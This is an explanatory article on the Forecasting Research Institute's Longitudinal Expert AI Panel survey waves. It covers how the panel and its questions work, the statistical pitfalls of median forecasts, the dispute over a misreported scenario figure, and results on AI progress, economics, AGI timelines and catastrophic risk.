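# The published survey waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP)

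## What is a LEAP wave, and which waves have been published?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey that collects informed people's numerical forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched it in June 2025 and plans to run a new survey about once a month for at least three years. FRI develops forecasting methods and applies them to high-stakes questions, including AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments in the 2010s showed that some amateurs consistently predict world events with unusual accuracy. Each round of LEAP is called a "wave" and has its own questions, survey dates and report.

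*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the project, criticizes the AI debate for bold claims on both sides that nobody can check. Heads of AI companies foresee superhuman systems within a few years, while skeptics foresee a modest bump in productivity. Most earlier surveys of AI experts polled authors at machine-learning conferences, usually once. LEAP surveys the same people every month, and FRI writes down in advance the rule it will use to settle, or "resolve", each question.

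### Who answers

By the time the first results came out, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI sought people a government would be likely to consult, so it invited highly cited AI researchers, prominent economists, contributors to leading AI models and research staff at think tanks. Twenty of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 54 of the 68 economists were professors.

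FRI's full list of candidates had about 4,000 names, so most of the people it wanted are not on the panel. Those who joined differ from the initial list in ways that could affect the results. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of the list. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the list. FRI corrects for this with raking, a standard polling method that adjusts how much each expert's answer counts until the weighted panel resembles the list in age, gender, education, experience and several other traits, including those two. The weighting also counts the four fields equally. Murphy and colleagues found that the weights left the headline results unchanged, but raking can only correct for traits that FRI recorded. If people who find AI exciting are more willing to fill in surveys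 about it, whatever their age or employer, the weights will not correct for that.

The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. FRI found them through Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of such forecasters. FRI invited 67, and a far larger share of them joined than of the experts it invited.

The third group is about 1,400 members of the US public. FRI drew them largely from especially diligent participants in its past studies, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. It weights their answers to match the US population. Even so, LEAP's "public" is probably more attentive than the public at large, because its members are willing to spend half an hour forecasting AI for $8.

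### From question to report

A wave starts with five or six questions, usually on a common theme. FRI takes ideas for questions from its panelists, academic papers, policy reports, prediction platforms and statements by AI leaders. It turns each idea into a question it can resolve, and adds background and, where possible, past figures for comparison. Writing clear questions is hard, and FRI dropped an early one, on AI use during school lessons, because too many panelists had misread it.

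Panelists then have roughly three to four weeks to answer. They enter numbers and write a short explanation of each forecast, called a rationale. In the first three waves, a typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and a typical superforecaster spent 90. The rationales from all groups totaled 1.7 million words.

FRI pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, and adds prizes for accuracy and for good rationales. The accuracy prizes use proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting what they believe. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a panelist thinks an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. A forecast for 2040 can't earn an accuracy prize until 2040, so FRI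 also includes questions that resolve within months or a few years, partly to see whether people who do well on those hold distinctive views about the long run.

The results come out as a full report on the LEAP website and a shorter post on Substack, a newsletter platform. FRI's full report *Wave 2* (2025), for instance, has the background and resolution details for each question, charts and tables by group, and an analysis of the arguments behind high and low forecasts. The Substack post covers a handful of findings.

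The short version can leave out explanations. Wave 5 included a question about when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting ability. The post noted that people disagreed about the significance of such a win. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that only the full report explained that they disagreed because many panelists thought the test's design favored AI. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its quotations from the two versions support this point.

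### The forms of question

The simplest forecasts are probabilities. In Wave 2, for example, FRI asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

For a quantity, such as the top AI score on a mathematics test, panelists usually give three numbers: their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 50th percentile, or median, is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. They think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of landing below their 25th percentile and the same chance of landing above their 75th. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles shows how unsure they are.

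Questions about timing work the same way, with years in place of amounts. In Wave 4, which FRI summarized in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, panelists forecast when three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. If an event may never happen, FRI splits the question. In Wave 8, the subject of FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked how likely artificial general intelligence was before 2100, and then in what year panelists expected it if it did come. Quoting only the year leaves out the chance that it doesn't come at all.

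A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. In Wave 9, on which FRI published *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated losses from cybercrime under slow AI progress and under rapid progress. The gap between the two estimates isn't necessarily the effect of faster AI alone, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, such as in investment or regulation. FRI says only that such questions "partially" identify the added risk. At most one of the scenarios will come about, so forecasts for the others can never be scored.

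In the most unusual type of question, panelists predict what the panel will say later. FRI uses this type when no official statistic could settle the question. In Wave 1, panelists predicted what share of the panel would pick each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress in 2030. In Wave 2, they predicted what share of LEAP's experts would agree, at the end of 2030, that a given weakness was still a serious limitation of the best AI systems.

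Such a share is easy to mistake for a probability. Someone who is certain that AI will progress moderately, but expects 20% of panelists to call it rapid, should answer 20% for the rapid scenario, even though their own probability of rapid progress is zero. The two numbers agree only if the 2030 panel is nearly unanimous. FRI initially reported the Wave 1 answers as the chance of each scenario, and changed its wording after readers objected.

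### What a "median expert" is

Most LEAP headlines are about the "median expert", who is not a person. Suppose five experts forecast the percentage of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. These numbers are invented:

| Expert | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| D | 10 | 30 | 60 |
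| E | 40 | 60 | 75 |

The median forecast is 15%, the third of the five values in the middle column when they are ranked. The median would be the same if the five experts had nearly agreed, answering 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, but here the highest forecast is 20 times the lowest.

The outer columns can mislead further. FRI takes the median of each column separately, which gives 10% for the 25th percentile and 20% for the 75th. No expert in the table gave that range, because the 10 came from D and the 20 from B, while the middle value of 15 came from C. Read together, the three medians can wrongly suggest a "median expert" who is fairly sure the answer lies near 15% and puts even odds on 10% to 20%. Murphy and colleagues warn that the range is not a normal confidence interval.

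Weighting can change the median. If A and B each counted double because people like them were scarce on the panel, the weighted median would be B's answer, and the headline figure would drop from 15% to 8%.

To capture the spread that the median leaves out, FRI fits a curve to each expert's three numbers and mixes the curves into one pooled distribution. The variance of that distribution, a measure of its spread, is the sum of two parts. The average variance of the individual curves reflects each expert's own doubt, and the variance of the curves' means reflects disagreement between experts. Across the first three waves, doubt accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

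FRI reports averages instead of medians for two questions, the one on the three scenarios and the one on the Technological Richter Scale. It does this because panelists divide 100% among several categories in these questions, and the medians of the categories need not add up to 100.

### The scenarios and the Richter scale

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are written descriptions of how capable AI might be by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers but not much better than it was in 2025. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate study, also used a rapid scenario, which gives a sense of this level of capability. In that study's scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and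 industrial tasks faster than people. LEAP's moderate scenario lies between its slow and rapid ones.

Each scenario describes many abilities together, but AI may not develop them all at the same pace. If AI in 2030 were superb at programming but clumsy at controlling robot hands, panelists would have to decide which scenario it resembled most. The scenarios also stop at 2030. When FRI asks about life expectancy in 2100 "if progress is rapid", it means rapid up to 2030, and panelists have to make their own assumptions about the next seventy years.

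The Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divide 100% probability among the levels AI could reach by 2040. An answer of 20% on level 7, 50% on level 8 and 30% on level 9 gives an expected level of 8.1. This average can show small shifts in opinion, and FRI repeated the question in Wave 8 to track them.

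### The published waves

FRI released the first three waves together on 10 November 2025, and results up to Wave 10 had appeared by early August 2026. The Wave 10 post is titled *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In the table, date ranges that begin with "between" are limits inferred from the waves on either side, and a dash marks a missing detail.

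| Wave | Survey dates | Published | Subject | Respondents | Accompanying paper or post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June–August 2025 | 10 November 2025 | Overall AI progress | — | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* |
| 2 | 18 August–15 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | AI for science | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters, 1,022 public | Same paper |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | 10 November 2025 | Adoption and social impact | — | Same paper |
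| 4 | 20 November–20 December 2025 | Between 20 December 2025 and 23 February 2026 | AI research and development | — | *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* |
| 5 | Between 20 December 2025 and 23 February 2026 | 23 February 2026 | Security and geopolitics (probable) | — | — |
| 6 | 9 February–2 March 2026 (probable) | Probably by 2 June 2026 | Economic effects (probable) | 231 experts, 55 superforecasters, 706 public | — |
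| 7 | Between 2 March and 20 April 2026 | Probably by 2 June 2026 | Robotics (probable) | — | — |
| 8 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Long-term capabilities and impact | At least 264 experts and superforecasters | *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* |
| 9 | 19 May–10 June 2026 | After 12 June 2026 | Major risks | — | *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* |
| 10 | 16 June–7 July 2026 | By early August 2026 | Benefits | — | *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* |

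The subjects of Waves 5 to 7 are inferred. In its Wave 8 post, FRI listed its recent subjects as robotics, economic effects, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development. AI research and development was the subject of Wave 4, so the list seems to run backward in time, which would make security and geopolitics Wave 5, economic effects Wave 6, and robotics Wave 7. The economics survey was still open when FRI published Wave 5, so it must have come later, and its dates fit the monthly slot for Wave 6. The placement of the other two subjects depends on the order of the list alone.

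Between Wave 2 and the economics survey, the number of experts fell from 277 to 231 and the public sample shrank by almost a third, while the superforecasters mostly stayed. A group's median can therefore change between waves because people left, as well as because people changed their minds. It is safer to compare matched panelists, those who answered the same question both times.

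## What did Waves 1 to 4 report?

The launch release covered 18 questions, six from each of the first three waves. FRI dropped the question on AI in schools, and two others took only written answers, which left 15 with forecasts. On most of those, the median expert expected AI to grow several-fold by 2030 from a small base. The table lists the main results from the white paper by Murphy and colleagues.

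| Wave | Quantity | Starting figure | Median expert, 2030 | Median expert, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best AI score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | 19% (April 2025) | 75% | — |
| 1 | Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | — |
| 1 | Change in US white-collar jobs since January 2025 | — | +2% | — |
| 2 | Share of papers in three sciences that engage with AI | 2–3% (2022) | About 30% | — |
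| 2 | AI-discovered share of sales of newly approved US drugs | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | AI's share of US electricity use | 1% (2024) | 7% | 12% |
| 3 | Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% or 4.1% (2024) | 18% | — |
| 3 | Global private investment in AI | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion | — |
| 3 | US adults who use AI for companionship daily | 6% (July 2025) | 15% | 30% |

### Wave 1: the speed of progress

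FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Experts with high forecasts cited recent jumps in scores and the newness of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those with low forecasts thought the fastest gains were over. Even so, three-quarters of experts expected AI to solve more than 60% of the problems by the end of 2030, and 23% expected a score of at least 90%.

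For self-driving cars, FRI had to estimate the starting point itself. It divided Waymo's roughly 36,000 rides a day by about 13.6 million US ride-hailing trips. Optimists noted that Waymo was more than doubling every year and that each new ride supplied data for improving the cars. Skeptics replied that the technology needs tuning city by city, "down to individual intersections", so success in Phoenix is weak evidence that it will succeed in Boston.

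The forecast for white-collar jobs was 2% growth by the end of 2030, against 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of experts expected a fall of 4% or more. Some argued that office work has always adapted to new technology, while others thought this time was different because language models are good at the writing, data analysis and symbol handling that office workers do. FRI used six occupations to stand for all white-collar work, and software developers make up more than a third of the jobs in that group, so the result depends heavily on what happens to programmers. FRI didn't ask how much of the change AI would cause, so the gap between 2% and 6.8% isn't an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

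Wave 1 also had the three-scenario question and the one on the Technological Richter Scale.

### Wave 2: science

Panelists expected AI to spread quickly through physics, materials science and medicine. The survey's measure counts papers whose abstracts contain AI-related keywords, so it misses papers that use AI without mentioning it there. Some panelists gave low forecasts because they expected AI to become so ordinary that researchers would stop mentioning it, just as they now rarely mention using a computer.

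The disagreement about drugs was mostly about clinical trials. Background material in the survey put the success rate of AI-discovered molecules at 80–90% in Phase I, the first round of human testing, which is well above the historical average. The rate in Phase II was about 40%, no better than usual. Optimists stressed the Phase I results, while skeptics stressed Phase II. Skeptics also pointed out that a drug typically takes more than ten years to get through trials and approval, which helps explain why the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up just 1.6% of new-drug sales in 2027.

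The electricity forecast of 7% of US consumption is about one and a half times what all the country's data centers used at the time of the survey, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted in its Wave 2 report. The 12% forecast for 2040 is close to the consumption of Texas. Experts who gave high forecasts cited technology companies' enormous building plans and competition with China. Those who gave low forecasts cited permits, transmission lines, more efficient chips and the chance that investors would lose patience with unprofitable AI companies. The high forecasters argued that greater efficiency would make computing cheaper, which would lead companies to do more of it.

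The other Wave 2 forecasts were about whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem and about AI's cognitive limitations. For the forecasts on limitations, FRI grouped panelists' written answers from Wave 1 into seven weaknesses, including hallucination, shallow reasoning and lack of long-term memory.

### Wave 3: adoption

Summaries of LEAP give the starting figure for work hours as either 2% or 4%, and both come from FRI. During the survey, panelists saw 2%, which FRI had taken from an early version of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A newer version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues used the midpoint, 4.1%, in the white paper. FRI's question text also confusingly called 2% the average of a range from 1.3% to 5.4%.

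The 18% forecast is nine times the 2% that FRI showed panelists, but only a little over four times the better estimate of 4.1%. The better estimate is the right baseline for measuring growth since 2024, though 2% is more useful for understanding what panelists had in mind. Many of them would probably have forecast more than 18% if FRI had shown them 4.1%.

The companionship forecast has a similar problem. The 6% comes from a poll whose respondents decided for themselves what "companionship" meant. FRI will settle the question with polls that may also cover emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships. A poll with broader wording could show an increase even if nobody changed their behavior. Panelists with high forecasts mostly pointed to loneliness and to AI companions becoming more emotionally intelligent. Others thought most people would find a machine unfulfilling.

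The median expert expected AI investment in 2030 to be double the 2024 total, with a one-in-four chance of $400 billion or more and the same chance of $175 billion or less. These figures are far smaller than the spending totals in the news because the data series excludes companies' spending on data centers and internal research.

FRI also asked how the best AI models with publicly released weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would compare with the best proprietary ones. In September 2025, the best proprietary models averaged 30.0% on a group of difficult tests, compared with 17.2% for the best models with public weights. The last Wave 3 question covered nine possible barriers to adoption, such as unreliability, cost and regulation, which FRI had compiled from written answers in Wave 2.

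### Doubt and disagreement

Across questions, experts' own doubt accounts for 49% of the variance and their disagreement for 51%. The split is similar for work hours in 2030. The pooled distribution of all the experts' forecasts on that question has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so its variance is 22 squared, or 484. Doubt accounts for 53% of that, or about 257, and disagreement for the remaining 227. Taking square roots gives about 16 points for doubt and 15 for disagreement.

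If debate brought all the experts to the same average forecast but left each as unsure as before, the standard deviation would fall only from 22 points to 16. If each expert instead became certain of their own average forecast, it would still be 15 points.

The split between disagreement and doubt varies by question. On AI-discovered drugs in 2030, disagreement accounts for 59% of the variance. Doubt accounts for only 37% of the variance in the public's forecasts, so by this measure the public was surer than the experts. All these percentages depend on FRI's fitted curves. Nobody gave FRI forecasts for the extremes, which have a large effect on variance, so the difference between 49% and 51% means little.

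### Who expects more from AI?

Murphy and colleagues found little sign that the experts disagree because they come from different fields. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of fields, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, with 57 to 97 people each in Wave 2, so modest differences could have gone undetected. But a large split between economists and AI company employees would probably have shown up.

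Experts and the public differed more. In 71% of 68 forecasts, the public expected significantly less progress than experts did, and in 21% it expected more. The median member of the public forecast 50% on FrontierMath in 2030 (experts forecast 75%), 10% of work hours (18%) and 12% of ride-hailing trips (20%). The 68 forecasts are not independent, because they come from only 14 questions and FRI counted each date and percentile separately. The typical gap was also modest. A randomly chosen expert would forecast more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

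To check whether the gap arose because the public put in less effort, FRI split 832 members of the public by their accuracy in an earlier study. The more accurate half expected less progress on some questions and more on others, which suggests that careless answers don't explain the gap.

Superforecasters were closer to the experts, and the two groups were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of forecasts, partly because there were few superforecasters and small samples make differences harder to detect. Where the groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less. Their median forecast for self-driving trips in 2030 was 8%, compared with the experts' 20%. Drugs were the big exception. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of new-drug sales in 2040, while experts expected 25% and the public 15%.

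The public also broke its usual pattern on one question, which turned out to be flawed. Its average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 26%, compared with 23% for experts.

### The dispute over the 23%

The 23% figure for the rapid scenario was a predicted share of panelists, not a probability. When FRI released the white paper, however, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best match that scenario.

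titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the difference with an example. A slightly simplified version has an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, the expert thinks 85% of the panel will call it rapid. If it doesn't, 20% will call it rapid anyway. The expected share is then

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

FRI scores this type of answer by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average they expect. This expert should therefore answer 35%. Reporting the 35% as a probability would overstate the expert's belief in rapid progress by half.

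Working backward shows how little the published number reveals. Each expert in this table should answer 23%:

| Panel's expected vote for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected vote if it isn't | Expert's own probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

FRI collected only the predicted vote, so it can't tell these experts apart.

Another problem is that some panelists probably answered the wrong question. The scenario descriptions run to several pages, with no reminder at the end of what FRI was asking. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading the question. FRI's staff described it differently in the main text and a footnote, and neither description matched the survey. titotal concluded that the result should always carry a caveat, because rewording the white paper can't establish what question people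 thought they were answering.

Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with first spotting the mistake, also complained that even the slow scenario is ambitious for 2030, because it has robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Offering it as the lowest option might have nudged panelists toward expecting more progress. Panelists who expected less could still pick "slow" as the best match, so the average of 28% for "slow" could include people who expected AI to stall completely.

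FRI corrected the white paper and its launch post, which now give 23% as the predicted share of panelists. It defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but that FRI can count votes and reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, the white paper's corresponding author, also argued that predicting what other experts will say helps separate the group's view from one stubborn person's quirks. titotal accepted the need for questions that FRI can score, but suggested also asking directly how likely each scenario is. In Wave 8, FRI asked for timelines for the rapid scenario.

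Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the white paper's five main findings, because several pieces of evidence support each one. titotal agreed that the other results stand, but thought the error mattered because few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general and FRI had featured this one prominently.

Both seem right to me. The finding that relied most on the 23% was that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Other evidence also suggests this. The median expert forecast slight growth in white-collar jobs, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. But the 23% can't be used to estimate how likely experts thought rapid progress was. The public's higher figure is also hard to interpret, because people with no idea how the panel would vote might reasonably answer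 about a third for each scenario, which would raise their average for "rapid".

### Wave 4: AI research and development

Some experts think AI will soon speed up AI research so much that AI capabilities explode. The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4 to collect forecasts about that possibility, and published the highlights in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One highlighted question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The others were about whom AI companies would hire, what they would be worth and how much they would build.

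At the 15 top technology companies in the survey, people with a year or less of experience made up about 7% of new hires, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected little recovery by 2040, to 7.8%, while superforecasters expected 10%. One panelist argued that companies could replace junior staff with a mix of contractors and AI tools, while others put more weight on the state of the economy. These forecasts cover only the share of new hires, so the number of junior jobs could still rise or fall.

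The median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. This is modest growth of roughly 7% a year at first and 5% a year in the 2030s. But experts were very unsure even about 2026. The median expert put a 25% chance on $21 million or more that year, which is above the central forecast for 2030, and a 25% chance on $13 million or less.

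Forecasts were more dramatic for when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2032. The public's median was a year earlier and the superforecasters' a year later, and all three groups gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the 2025 figure for top AI companies. The two forecasts can both be right, since three extreme cases would barely affect the average at large companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a less extreme prediction, that there would be ten-person companies worth $1 billion "pretty soon".

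Panelists also expected many new data centers to be built. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's hyperscale data centers, those with a capacity of 100 megawatts or more, had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert forecast 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about 2.6 times the 2024 figure. Superforecasters forecast 86 gigawatts and the public 83. All three forecasts fall within the agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

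The panelists agreed on the numbers but disagreed about what they mean. The Forecasting Research Institute found in the rationales that some panelists saw high valuations and rapid construction as signs of a bubble. Others thought AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would let companies earn far more without hiring more people.

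## What did Wave 5 and later waves report?

### Waves 5 to 7: security, economics and robotics

In Wave 5, which was probably about security and geopolitics, participants forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. According to Good Judgment, those who thought the test favored AI noted that many of its questions are about weather, sports and finance, where AI has plenty of data, and that FRI tests so many AI systems that one could eventually pass by luck.

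In February and early March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave the LEAP panel an economics survey, probably Wave 6. It was a shorter version of the survey used in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study that FRI and outside coauthors released in March 2026. The study had a separate sample of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, according to FRI. The 14% chance of rapid progress came from the economists in that sample, so it is not a LEAP result.

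The LEAP version covered economic growth, wealth inequality and the labor force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. These are the median expert's forecasts for the United States:

| Quantity | Year | No scenario given | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2030 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2050 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
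| Labor force participation | 2030 | 61.5% | 62.0% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| Labor force participation | 2050 | 59.3% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 52.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 2030 | 72.9% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 2050 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 77.6% | 81.0% |

Experts expected labor force participation, which was 62.6% in 2025, to fall by 2050 even if AI progress is slow. They expected it to fall by more than ten points in the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the richest tenth of American households last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939.

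Panelists also said how likely each scenario was. The median expert gave 20% to rapid progress, 50% to moderate and 24% to slow. FRI reports these answers as probabilities, which titotal had suggested collecting after the dispute over Wave 1. LEAP's economists gave rapid progress a median of 20%, compared with 10% among economists in the separate study. It is hard to explain the difference because the two samples differ and some economists in the separate study had answered as early as October.

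Experts from different fields had mostly agreed in the first three waves, but they disagreed about what rapid progress would do to the economy. The median economist forecast growth of 4.0% in 2050 in that scenario, compared with 5.5% for computer scientists and 6.0% for people in AI industry and policy. Forecasts varied even more within the industry and policy group, where the middle half ran from 3.7% to 11.1%.

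Wave 7 was probably about robotics. FRI's posts on the next three waves mention the robotics survey but don't include any of its forecasts.

### Wave 8: AGI and AI's effects on people

In Wave 8, FRI repeated the question about AI's impact on society and added questions about the rapid scenario, long software tasks and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Because people use "AGI" to mean many things, FRI defined it for the survey. The AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

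Under this definition, a system that fell short in even one office occupation would not qualify. But it could cost much more than a human worker. An AI that did the work of a $50-an-hour accountant for $250 an hour would qualify, though most firms would keep the accountant. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the wave defines AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition requires more skill and sets no price limit, so it doesn't match the one used for the forecasts.

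Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a question FRI plans to resolve by a vote. The median forecast was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Because these dates apply only if AGI comes, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly

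0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. That is halfway between the 50% experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, which suggests a date around 2057.

These figures are approximate because the two medians can come from different people. Here is an invented panel of three experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if it comes | Overall chance by 2050 |
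|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians of the two middle columns, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 27%. These differ because A thinks AGI is nearly certain but far off, while C thinks it will come soon or not at all. If the people who were surest of AGI also expected it soonest, B would be in the middle of every column and 40% would be correct. That pattern seems more natural, so 40% is a reasonable estimate, but we would need the individual answers to check it.

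FRI also asked how AI would affect the United States and its people over the next 20 years. The table shows the share of each group that held each view. A dash means the post gives no figure.

| View | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | — | 36.9% |
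| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The public was split on difficult decisions, with 39% expecting people to get worse at them. Experts were as pessimistic as the public about relationships, which makes their Wave 3 forecast that 30% of US adults would use AI for companionship every day by 2040 more worrying. Unlike most LEAP answers, these are opinions that FRI would struggle to score even in 2046. For instance, whether people have become better at making difficult decisions depends on whether someone who always follows good advice from a machine counts as making the decision.

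### Wave 9: risks

The public was less hopeful than experts about AI but also thought an AI disaster was less likely. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median member of the public said 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. This fits the first three waves, in which the public usually expected less change from AI.

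One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so the 62% covers events of very different sizes. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transportation accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62% by 50% gives roughly a 31% overall chance by 2035, with the same caution about multiplying medians.

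FRI set a far higher threshold for a "global catastrophe". More than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period must die by the end of it, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. These are the median expert's forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
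| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute described this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 forecasts differ about twelvefold. The 2030 ratio is the least reliable, because few people can tell a 0.08% chance from a 0.2% chance. If the median expert had answered 0.2% for slow progress, the 2030 ratio would also have been five.

Panelists with high forecasts and those with low forecasts agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after a smaller disaster. Some expected it to bring protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

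The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduced a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models, cites the Wave 9 report for a different pair of numbers. It puts experts' chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, without mentioning a scenario. Both lie between the slow and rapid forecasts, as an overall estimate should. In fact, giving the rapid scenario a weight of about 25% and the slow scenario the rest produces both numbers almost exactly:

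0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08% ≈ 0.3%

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

The match could be a coincidence, since this calculation ignores the moderate scenario. Still, the weight is close to the 20% that the median expert assigned to rapid progress in the economics survey, so the two waves' answers are at least consistent.

Experts also forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. Under rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. FRI also calculated AI's share of the total risk in each person's forecasts, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Dividing the 2% AI risk under slow progress by 30% gives a total risk of nearly 7%, which leaves about 5% for other causes, roughly the same as under rapid progress. These medians suggest that experts expected rapid progress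 to increase the risk from AI without much reducing other risks.

The share of risk that panelists attribute to AI depends partly on how they classify causes. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, one panelist might count the deaths as AI-related while another attributed them to the virus. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a small share thought the older dangers were substantial without it.

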